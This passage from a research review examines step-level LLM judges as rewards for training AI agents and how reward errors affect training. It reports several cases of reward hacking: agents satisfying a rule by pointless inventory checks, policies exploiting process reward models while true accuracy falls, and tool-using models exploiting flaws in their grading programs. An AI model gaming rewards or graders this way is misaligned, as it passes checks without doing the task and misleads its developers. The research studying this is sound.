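| GraphGPO with Jev | 94.0% | 93.6% | 75.9% |

These figures are averages over three training runs, except for GraphGPO without Jev on ALFWorld (one run) and GRPO on WebShop (two runs).

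The gains over GRPO are large. At the start of training, all eight attempts failed on nine of the 16 ALFWorld tasks in a batch, so the policy could learn almost nothing about those tasks from outcomes, but Jev could still reward the better steps. After training on outcomes only, the agent returned to a place it had already visited on 43% of its ALFWorld steps and went somewhere new on 14%. With Jev, the first share was 24% and the second 38%.

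The judge added much less to GiGPO and GraphGPO, which already give credit to individual steps. It raised scores by 5 to 7 points on ALFWorld and by 2 to 4 on WebShop, where the gain was no larger than the spread between repeated runs.

A whole ALFWorld run took less time with Jev than without it, even including scoring time, because the agents soon learned to finish earlier.

Jev's high scores for going to new places and handling objects might only reflect a simple preference for steps that do something. To test this, the researchers replaced Jev with a rule that approved every valid step that had an effect and didn't repeat an earlier one with the same result. After 60 updates, the agent trained with the rule solved 11% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37% for the agent trained on outcomes alone and 72% for the agent trained with Jev. The agent trained with the rule had learned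 to look around and check its inventory, which satisfied the rule without helping with the task. Each result comes from one run. They show that Jev's labels were more useful for training than this rule, though a stricter rule that approved only going to new places and handling relevant objects might have worked better.

### Reasonable scores that taught the agent to stop buying

The first version of the method failed on WebShop, and more accurate scores might not have prevented this. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so Jev gave its purchases an average score of 0.08, which seems fair. It gave searches an average of 0.46. The update compared every step with the average for all steps, 0.20, so it discouraged buying and encouraged searching, whatever the agent bought or searched for. In a pilot run, purchases fell from 39 to 23 per 128 attempts within three updates, although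 no attempt can succeed without a purchase.

Fan, Zheng and colleagues solved this by comparing each step only with steps of the same kind. The agent then learns from the scores which purchases are better than others, and from the outcome reward how often to buy. The researchers also reduced the judge's weight to 0.3, because at full weight the agent learned to put off buying.

Anyone using such a judge can check for this problem before training starts by averaging the judge's scores for each kind of action. On ALFWorld, the actions that complete tasks scored well above the overall average of 0.15, with 0.37 for picking something up and 0.35 for heating, cooling or cleaning it. Comparing all steps with that one average therefore pushed the agent toward these actions.

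The results don't support the paper's claim that "the last mile of agentic RL is now closed by decision models", which would mean that the problem of assigning credit to an agent's steps has been solved. They cover one commercial judge, one small policy and two environments, and in the second environment the researchers had to change the comparison and the weight and rewrite the question after pilot runs. Adding the judge to GiGPO also lowered success on two-object tasks in familiar rooms from 81% to 68%, although this figure varied a lot between runs.

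The WebShop test is also easier than it looks, because about nine in ten of its goals can appear in training. On goals the agent had never trained on, Jev raised success with GRPO from 69.2% to 77.0%, based on one run with Jev and one without. That 7.8-point gain is smaller than the 13 points in the main comparison, but still substantial.

### When the judge supplies the only reward

In the experiments so far, the training signal still included whether the agent had succeeded. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) trained an agent on a judge's comparisons alone. The agent was a small neural network steering a simulated spacecraft onto a landing pad, not a language model. Yu added a requirement that the craft land on the left half of the pad, which is not part of the game's own reward.

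Eight attempts start from the same position. At every twentieth step, the judge, Gemini-3.5-flash-lite, reads a description of how each unfinished attempt went from that point on, and ranks them. The labels therefore concern what followed a moment in the attempt, rather than a single action. All actions in the next 20 steps get the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{\text{attempts that } i \text{ beats} - \text{attempts that beat } i}{n - 1}$$

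where $n$ is the number of attempts in the ranking. An attempt that beats five of the other seven and loses to two gets 3/7, or about +0.43.

Before training, Yu checked that the judge could apply the new requirement. Given one landing on the left and one on the right, it preferred the left one 98% of the time. But the craft crashed in every attempt throughout the first five training runs.

The check had covered the wrong comparisons. An untrained agent nearly always crashes, so the judge mostly had to compare one crash with another. The descriptions left out the craft's speed and whether its legs had touched the ground, so the judge couldn't distinguish a near-landing from a high-speed impact. Yu added these details and trained five more agents.

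| Source of reward | Landed | Crashed | On the left, if it didn't crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game's own reward | 81% | 5% | 52% |
| True comparisons | 92% | 2% | 80% |
| Judge, first descriptions | 0% | 100% | – |
| Judge, fuller descriptions | 27% | 30% | 99% |

Yu made the true comparisons at the same 20-step intervals, using a formula that included the new requirement. The first row isn't directly comparable with the others because it comes from a different training method, PPO.

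With the fuller descriptions, all five agents learned to stay on the left, which the game's own reward could not have taught them. But they landed much less often than agents trained on true comparisons. The judge agreed with the true comparisons only 60% to 69% of the time during training, although it had agreed 98% of the time in the initial check.

Yu attributes the low landing rate to the judge doing little better than guessing when it compared crashes that were almost equally bad. Another experiment in the same paper makes it doubtful that this is the full explanation. On the ordinary landing task, Yu reversed about a quarter of the true comparisons. The agent's average score fell from 262 to 70 when the reversals were spread evenly, but only to 258 when they were concentrated on near-ties. The judge in the left-landing experiment also got 22% of the clearly different crashes wrong,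 and those errors are much more like the evenly spread reversals.

The landing rate may also understate how well the agents did. The remaining 43% of attempts ended when time ran out. In a separate test of the judge, Yu looked at pairs in which one craft had come to rest and the other had run out of time. In 76% of those timeouts, the craft was already standing still on both legs, but the game did not count it as landed because its engines were still firing slightly. If that also happened here, some of the 43% were effectively landings.

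Asking the judge to score attempts instead of rank them would probably have been worse. In that separate test, it agreed with the true order on 64% of pairs when it ranked the attempts and 57% when it scored each one from 0 to 10. It gave the same few scores repeatedly, so nearly half of the pairs were tied.

### Training the judge along with the agent

As an agent changes, its judge has to assess new kinds of attempts. In *RLAnything*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) kept training the judge as the agent learned. On ALFWorld, the agent was a 7B model and the judge was a 14B model. On OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, the agent and judge were separate copies of the same 8B model.

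The judge votes three times on each step, +1 for good and −1 for bad. The step's reward is

$$R = O + \frac{v_1 + v_2 + v_3}{3}$$

where $O$ is +1 if the attempt succeeded and −1 if it failed. A step in a successful attempt that all three votes call bad gets 0, and so does a step in a failed attempt that all three call good.

The judge learns from the same number, because each vote $v$ earns the reward $R\,v$. When the votes disagree, training favours the vote for "good" in a successful attempt, where $R$ is never negative, and the vote for "bad" in a failed one. The judge therefore learns to predict from the record so far whether the attempt will succeed. If all three votes agree, they earn the same reward and the judge learns nothing from the step, even if all three are wrong.

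The researchers added one part of the system at a time. In the last version, another language model also rewrote tasks that the agent found too easy or too hard.

| | Success, ALFWorld | Judge's step accuracy, ALFWorld | Success, OSWorld | Judge's step accuracy, OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.0% | 47.0% | 40.4% | 86.0% |
| Agent trained, judge fixed | 51.1% | 47.0% | 48.3% | 86.0% |
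| Agent and judge trained | 55.6% | 52.4% | 49.6% | 88.7% |
| Agent and judge trained, tasks adjusted | 60.2% | 56.4% | 52.1% | 91.3% |

Training the judge was associated with gains in the agent's success rate of 4.5 points on ALFWorld and 1.3 points on OSWorld. The gains were smaller on tasks of a different kind from those in training, at 2.5 and 0.2 points respectively.

The judge's accuracy here means its agreement with the majority vote of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. The trend was the same when the researchers used a model from another family as the reference, but neither check involved people. On ALFWorld, the judge's accuracy began at 47% on a question with two possible answers. Its $J$ could still have been positive, but accuracy this low makes it hard to say how much of the agent's first 12-point gain came from the judge and how much from the outcome.

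The table has no row for training on outcomes alone. Wang, Xie and colleagues compare that with the combined reward only in training curves, where the combined reward does better. A test on ALFWorld measured the effect of the judge's weight more precisely. After 100 updates, the agent solved 48.0% of tasks when the judge's votes had a quarter of their normal weight, 54.1% at the normal weight and 53.3% at four times that weight. The votes therefore seem to have helped, and training tolerated a much heavier weight on them than it did with the reasoning judge in *TRIAGE* on WebShop.

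The researchers also report that the agent learned more from the trained judge's votes alone than from outcomes alone. That could be useful for computer tasks, where someone has to write a program to check each outcome. But this judge had learned from outcomes, so the result doesn't show that a developer can do without outcomes from the start.

### A judge that knows the final score

*AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested step labels on agents that use software tools. The agents operated everyday apps through code in AppWorld and handled BFCL conversations that require several rounds of function calls. A large model, Qwen-Max, read each whole attempt with its final score and labelled every step good or bad. The researchers standardised these labels separately from the final scores, multiplied them by a weight, and gave each step the sum of its own reward and all later ones.

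The instructions tied the labels closely to the attempt's outcome. In a successful attempt, the judge had to label even neutral steps bad. In a failed one, it could label a step good only if the step corrected or reduced an error. A sensible search in an attempt that later failed would therefore be labeled bad, which is one of the mistakes step rewards are supposed to correct.

Agents trained with the labels still had higher average success rates than agents trained without them in every comparison. All the agents trained on tasks that a language model had written, some with and some without a system that reminded them of lessons from earlier attempts. The success rates are averaged over eight attempts at each test task.

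| Training | AppWorld, 7B | BFCL, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tasks | 23.2% | 49.0% | 44.3% | 60.3% |
| Generated tasks and step labels | 25.7% | 56.8% | 47.8% | 64.9% |
| Generated tasks and past lessons | 26.3% | 53.3% | 45.4% | 62.8% |
| Generated tasks, past lessons and step labels | 32.4% | 57.9% | 48.7% | 66.5% |

The eight gains range from 2.5 to 7.8 points. The table doesn't show how much results varied between repeated training runs, so any single gain could be partly luck, but luck is unlikely to explain all eight. However, the researchers tuned the weight of the step labels, which gives the versions with labels a small advantage.

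The outcome reward on the generated tasks also came from a language model, so judges supplied the whole training signal. Programs checked the results on the test tasks. Unlike Yu's agents, these began with some ability, since the untrained 14B model solved 18% of AppWorld tasks and 42% of BFCL tasks. The judge was also given the final score. Either difference may explain why these agents improved steadily while Yu's first ones never stopped crashing.

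### Judges that run checks

In these experiments, every judge labeled an agent's steps from a record of the attempt and could not open files or query a database itself, although Shi and colleagues found in AJ-Bench that access to tools makes some judges better at telling whether a whole attempt succeeded.

The closest experiment trained a model to write programs, which it does in one answer instead of in steps. Wang, Xie and colleagues had the judge write tests, which a computer then ran on the programs. Training the judge raised the share of correct tests from 28% to 73% on LiveBench, one of their three test sets, but the share of problems that the policy solved rose only from 38.8% to 40.0%. The policy's reward may already have been good enough that improving the judge made little difference. A developer therefore can't assume that a much more accurate judge will produce a much better agent.

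### Choosing among finished attempts

Step labels can also be useful without training, if the agent tries a task several times and a judge picks the best attempt. The results vary with the judge. In AgentProcessBench, the judge with the most accurate step labels wasn't the best at picking attempts, and in AgentRM, a prompted judge with 8 billion parameters did slightly worse than no selection. A judge's mistakes also do less harm in these tests than in training, because a wrong choice affects only one answer and doesn't change the agent.

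## When errors average out and when the agent learns to exploit them

Most of the controlled evidence on reward errors concerns final answers in mathematics and code. Researchers know the right answers there, so they can corrupt the reward by a chosen amount and measure the effect. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors and concludes that the damage depends less on how often a reward is wrong than on whether the policy can learn to cause the error. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy use a Qwen model.

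They distinguish three kinds of error, which the household game can illustrate:

- **Random errors** depend only on whether the step was good. For example, the judge labels an inventory check good in one attempt and labels an identical check bad in the next.
- **Systematic errors** follow some feature of the task or the step. Suppose one kitchen has an unusual name for its sink, and the judge labels every wash there useless. The agent learns the wrong lesson about that kitchen, but it can't choose its kitchen, so it can't collect extra reward from the error.
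- **Exploitable errors** are systematic errors that the agent can trigger to gain reward. If the judge labels every examination of an object as progress, the agent can examine the same mug twenty times.

### Random errors

Training can work even when many rewards are wrong at random. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics questions while a program reversed the rewards on 40% of them. The model's score on MATH-500, a test of 500 problems, rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without reversals. The discrimination index $J$ of those rewards was 0.2. When the program reversed the rewards on half the questions, $J$ was zero and the model learned nothing.

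Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the program reversed only 30%. $J$ was 0.4, which should have slowed learning without stopping it.

Qwen models may be a poor guide here, because they can improve on this test when trained with almost any reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones, while Llama models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one possible reason is that the Qwen model had already been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

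When training has a fixed length, slower learning also produces a worse model. In a code-writing experiment by Rad and colleagues, the model scored 20.8 with correct rewards. With a $J$ of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors rejected good programs and 14.6 when most errors accepted bad ones. In another study, random reversals lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. That study left out the usual limit on how far one update can move the policy, and restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test.

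### Reversing one reward or a whole group

Two sets of rewards with the same error rate can have quite different effects. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models to write short Python programs and rewarded each program according to the share of three tests it passed. They then reversed 10% of the test results in four different ways.

| Results reversed together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
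|---|---|---|
| None (correct rewards) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All tests, for every program in the group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for every program in the group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests, for one program | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test, for one program | 0.854 | 0.875 |

The figures are each model's best average reward on 90 held-out problems, measured with correct tests. Before training, Qwen scored 0.487 and GLM 0.609. Errors that affected single programs lowered the reward by 3 to 5 points, while errors shared by the whole group lowered it by about 1. Most of the noisy settings have only one or two training runs, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

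$J$ is 0.8 in all four versions, so it can't explain the difference. The explanation lies in how GRPO compares attempts within a group. Reversing every reward in a group turns each advantage $A$ into $-A$. If this happens to a share $p$ of groups, the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

At 10%, nine groups in ten are entirely correct and the tenth pushes in exactly the wrong direction, so 80% of the signal survives.

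Reversing rewards independently disturbs many more groups than reversing whole groups at once. With eight attempts, pass/fail rewards and a 10% chance of reversing each reward, the chance that at least one is wrong is $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%. The effect is worst when all eight attempts have failed. Correct rewards then produce no update, and neither does reversing the whole group, because all eight rewards are equal in both cases. Reversing a single reward gives that failed attempt an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven −0.38 each.

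Errors in step labels are more like the separate reversals, because a judge labels each step individually and can get one wrong but its neighbours right. Step labels may therefore not have the tolerance that Plesner and colleagues found for whole groups. However, some random errors cancel out across the many steps of an attempt, and methods such as *TRIAGE* give the labels only a small weight. No experiment has measured the combined effect.

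### Errors that never change

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) conflict much less than their titles suggest, because the two studies used different errors.

Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up. When they reversed whole groups, Qwen3 8B stayed within one point of the clean result at error rates up to 20%, although the margin of error at 20% allows a loss of nearly three points. At 30%, the loss was about two points.

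Zhu and Kang instead replaced the correct answers in the training data with wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced. Earlier researchers had used the same data and reported that models learned almost as well from it as from correct answers. But Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. After they removed these, the model trained on wrong answers alone scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than the one trained on correct answers, and did no better than a model rewarded for putting its answer in the right format.

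These errors don't average out. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12, but the model often gets 15 and the answer key also says 15. The model then gets a reward every time it repeats its mistake. Average rewards during training were 149% higher when the answer key had the wrong answers than when it had the right ones, because the model already tended to give the wrong ones.

The error rates in the two studies also measure different things. Reversing the rewards on a question approves every wrong answer to it, whereas a wrong answer key approves only one. Reversing half the rewards therefore leaves nothing to learn from, while getting half the answer keys wrong does less damage. Zhu and Kang tried five modified training methods on such data, and all finished 3 to 7 points below plain GRPO with correct answers. One of these methods corrects for reward errors, but it fell short even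 when the researchers supplied the true error rate. At a 10% error rate, the two studies found similar losses, 1.5 points from wrong keys and under one point from whole-group reversals.

The effect of wrong answer keys also depends on the model and its earlier training. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, also used the model's own most common wrong answers as the incorrect keys. Their Qwen models kept improving at mathematics and science with up to 70% of the keys wrong, while Llama models' results suffered at 50%. The studies measure success differently, and continuing to improve is easier than matching a model trained on correct answers. A small Llama model learned despite 70% wrong keys after the researchers had trained it on more mathematical text and examples of written-out reasoning.

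Rahman and colleagues also found that a Llama model's reward rose about as fast with wrong keys as with right ones. A developer who watched only the training reward would have missed the problem.

Mistakes in real data do similar harm. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples used to train models to turn questions into database queries, and corrected 62% of them. Five models trained on the uncorrected examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones. This experiment is the closest of these to training an agent because the models could revise a query over several turns, but the reward still covered only the final result.

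Other systematic errors are nearly harmless. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, tests that passed some bad programs raised the training reward by about 8 points but did not change accuracy on new problems. These bad programs did not become more common over 800 training steps.

A judge that consistently misapplies a refund policy mislabels the same step in every attempt, as a wrong answer key would, so more attempts won't correct the error.

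### How accurate a judge has to be

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing how accurate a judge must be to do more good than harm. It tested judges on 2,000 answers, half of them right. Each judge saw a reference answer and decided whether the model's answer matched it. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO, using four of these judges in separate runs.

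| Judge | Accuracy | $J$ | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61% | 0.22 | Worse than before training |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81% | 0.62 | Worse than before training |
| Qwen3-4B | 92% | 0.84 | Improved |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95% | 0.90 | Improved |

The last column follows Gupta and Joshi's summary. $J$ is calculated from the accuracy, using the fact that it equals twice the accuracy minus 1 when there are equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

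If Qwen3-1.7B's errors had been random, a $J$ of 0.62 should have been more than enough for learning. Either its errors must have favoured some wrong answers over others, or its $J$ must have been much lower on the policy's answers. Both are plausible. On another 1,000 answers, chosen because stronger judges disagreed about them, Qwen3-1.7B was right only 51.5% of the time, compared with the 70.9% it would have scored by rejecting every answer.

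The experiment doesn't establish 81% or 92% accuracy as a threshold for step labels, because it covers one small policy and no judge between those two figures. The judges were also given the right answer, which a judge of an agent's steps usually doesn't have. Without it, Qwen3-4B's accuracy dropped from 92% to 74%. The judge supplied the entire reward in this experiment, whereas most methods for agents add a judge's labels to a program's check of the outcome. In *TRIAGE*, a judge with well under 81% accuracy still improved the web-shop agent.

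Even for final answers, the threshold doesn't hold in general. Plesner and colleagues replaced their program tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge and then with a 30-billion-parameter one. Qwen3 8B, which scored 0.487 before training, reached 0.704 with the small judge and 0.871 with the large one. But with the small judge, the score peaked early and fell to 0.652, while the reward the judge gave kept rising.

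### When the score rises and performance doesn't

A reward that rises while true performance stalls or falls is the usual sign of an exploitable error. Egashira and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, deliberately caused this in arithmetic tasks by having the checking program accept any answer with an irrelevant feature. In the worst case, the trained model solved 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% when the checks were correct. With a different feature, accuracy stopped rising at 64.3%. When the program accepted answers with the feature only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

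Performance dropped more when the feature brought more extra reward and when the model already produced it more often before training. The same error can therefore be harmless for one policy and ruinous for another. Chance also matters. When another team trained a policy ten times against the same judge, five of the runs collapsed.

Step scorers have the same weakness. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) trained models on mathematics with a process reward model that scores each line of a solution. In one version, the product of these scores was the only reward. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 31.2% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, compared with 71.1% when trained on final answers. On the harder MATH-500, the figures were 14.2% and 39.8%. A 7-billion-parameter model lost less than one point on either test.

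A second step scorer showed that the reward had become misleading. On a set of hard problems, solutions from a policy trained on the product averaged 0.51 on the scorer used in training and 0.03 on the second. A policy trained with *VeriGate*'s own method, which relies mostly on final answers, averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Each policy solved fewer than 2% of those problems, so the high score from the training scorer did not reflect more correct answers.

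*Reward Under Attack* (2026) measured the problem by training a policy against a process reward model and then rephrasing the policy's responses. Gupta and Joshi report that 43% of the reward gained in training disappeared, so that part depended on how the responses were worded. The remaining 57% isn't necessarily real improvement, because a scorer can also reward mistakes that remain after rephrasing.

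### Why testing the judge beforehand doesn't rule this out

An exploitable error may be rare in the fixed set of attempts used for an accuracy test. Suppose an agent takes a certain useless action in one attempt in a thousand, and the judge always rewards it. A test on 1,000 attempts would contain about one example, which would have almost no effect on the judge's measured accuracy. A training run of 150 updates with 128 attempts each would contain about 19 examples even if the action stayed that rare, but each reward makes the action more common.

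A judge can also get worse because the policy improves. In one test that involved no training, a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

Attacking the judge before training the agent catches only some of these errors. The process reward model in *Reward Under Attack* had resisted one common kind of automated attack, but a policy learned to exploit it. In another study, researchers searched for inputs that fooled a judge and retrained the judge to reject them. This prevented all eight collapses seen earlier, but a new search found inputs that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

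It is therefore safer to check the judge on the policy's latest attempts throughout training. A developer can compare the judge's labels with a program's check of the outcome, labels from a second judge in another model family, or human labels on a small sample.

### Keeping the outcome reward in charge

*VeriGate*'s remedy is to use the step scorer only when every attempt in a group has failed. If some attempts succeed and others fail, training uses only the final answers. The results for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy show how much this rule matters.

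| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 71.1% | 39.8% |
| Product of step scores, always | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| Product of step scores, only when all attempts fail | 71.0% | 39.6% |
| Credit for each step, always | 67.7% | 34.0% |
| Credit for each step, only when all attempts fail | 72.1% | 41.6% |

The rule removed nearly all the damage, but the step scores then added little. Agrawal and colleagues report an average improvement of about 20% over final answers alone. That figure averages relative gains on six tests, the largest from a test where the score rose from 15% to 28%. In percentage points, the average gain is 3.0 for the smaller policy and 1.6 for the larger one.

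The outcome reward can't correct the scorer when every attempt fails, and this happens often. The smaller policy failed every attempt at 46% of MATH problems before training, and at 40% after one pass through the data. This also happens on hard agent tasks. The untrained agent in Fan, Zheng and colleagues' experiments failed every attempt at more than half of its ALFWorld tasks, so under *VeriGate*'s rule a judge would have controlled training on those.

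Agrawal and colleagues prove that their method ignores any change that raises or rescales the credit of all steps in a group equally, so a policy can't gain from a habit that raises every attempt's credit by the same amount. The proof doesn't cover habits that raise some attempts' credit more than others'. Each step's credit is the sum of its own score and all later scores, so if scores are never negative, adding steps can raise the credit of earlier ones. If every step scores 0.5, the first step of an eight-step attempt gets a credit of 4, while the first step of a four-step attempt gets 2. An agent might therefore learn to take pointless extra actions.

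A habit the agent learns from failed groups can also persist elsewhere, because the outcome reward doesn't discourage actions that leave the chance of success unchanged.

Occasional correct rewards are a weaker safeguard. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty check with a correct one at some training steps. Doing this at every tenth step was enough to make a permanent stall temporary, but preventing a collapse required the correct check at every second step. Even then, the model kept producing the feature that the faulty check rewarded.

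### Training a step scorer on wrong labels

Wrong labels can also enter earlier, when researchers train the step scorer. A scorer trained on many examples can ignore random errors, but it will learn any consistent error and pass it on to the policy.

Labels from repeated continuations are consistently too lenient, because they count a wrong step as right whenever the model later recovers. Xie and colleagues trained a scorer on about a million such labels and tested it on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first mistake in a mathematical solution or recognise that there is none. The scorer had learned to be lenient too. On grade-school problems, it approved 93% of correct solutions but found the mistake in only 33% of flawed ones.

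They tried two remedies. They first discarded continuations that succeeded by revising the step in question. They then replaced labels with the scorer's own predictions where the two differed widely, retrained the scorer, and repeated the process. F1 in the table is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on flawed and correct solutions, averaged over four sets of problems. The last column shows how often the scorer picked a correct solution from eight.

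| Labels used to train the scorer | F1 | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| From continuations | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After discarding continuations that revised the step | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| After relabelling as well | 57.4 | 75.9% |

Discarding those continuations raised the labels' agreement with people by less than 3 points, but the scorer's F1 rose by 14. Removing a consistent error evidently helped much more than you would expect from the small change in agreement. Relabelling is riskier, because a scorer that is confidently wrong will add its own mistake to the data. The practical gains were modest. The first scorer did worse than taking the model's most likely solution (72.7%), and the best one did no better than choosing the most common answer among the eight (75.8%).

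Noisy step labels can even be worse than none. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, used a public set of mathematical solutions with labels from continuations, discarded those labels and kept only whether each final answer was right. For a solution with $T$ steps, their scorer estimates the probability $p_t$ that a mistake has occurred by step $t$, and combines these estimates into one for the whole solution:

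$$\hat{p} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how strongly the weights $w_t$ favour the most suspicious steps. Training compares $\hat{p}$ with the final result, so the scorer must learn to locate errors without being given their positions. It scored an F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for the same model trained on the discarded labels.

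The method assumes that one wrong step makes the whole solution wrong. That is reasonable for most proofs but often false for agents, which can correct their mistakes. Jia and colleagues describe an adaptation for self-correcting reasoning, but they tested the method only on mathematics.

More labels don't compensate for bad ones either. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, studied scorers for problems that include images. Their data had 565,000 solutions, with a step labeled right if any of 16 continuations from it succeeded. A scorer trained on a selected tenth of the solutions did as well as one trained on all of them. The best solutions for training contained both right and wrong steps, and most continuations from their "right" steps succeeded.

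To separate these two properties, the researchers compared two subsets, each a quarter of the data, with similar shares of wrong steps (11% and 13%). The scorer trained on the subset with more reliable "right" labels did better. The scorer trained on the other subset still did better than one trained on a random quarter of the data, in which fewer than 4% of steps were wrong, so a scorer needs examples of mistakes even if some of the "right" labels are doubtful.

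### What carries over to agents

The same arithmetic shows how errors change the average update for agents, because it doesn't depend on what the policy is doing. But tolerable error rates found in other settings can't be applied to agents, since these rates already vary widely between two language models trained on the same mathematics.

Exploitation does happen in agent environments, as Fan, Zheng and colleagues found when they replaced their judge with a simple rule. Models can exploit outcome checks too. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, the rate at which 13 leading tool-using models exploited flaws in their grading programs ranged from 0% to 22.3%. Fixing the graders reduced the rate of exploitation from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering success on the tasks.

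*TRIAGE* trained agents with better and worse judges, so Gupta and Joshi's claim that training studies of agentic verification do not yet exist is too strong. But the judges in *TRIAGE* differed in several ways at once, and none of these studies inserted a known kind of error into a language-model agent's step labels. Yu came closest, by reversing comparisons for the simulated spacecraft.

ALFWorld would suit the missing test because a program can track every object and supply nearly correct labels. Researchers could corrupt 10% of the labels in each of three sets of runs: at random in the first, only in certain kitchens in the second, and only for an action the agent can repeat at will in the third. The test would also show whether longer attempts help by giving random errors more chances to cancel, or do harm by giving the agent more chances to repeat the rewarded action.
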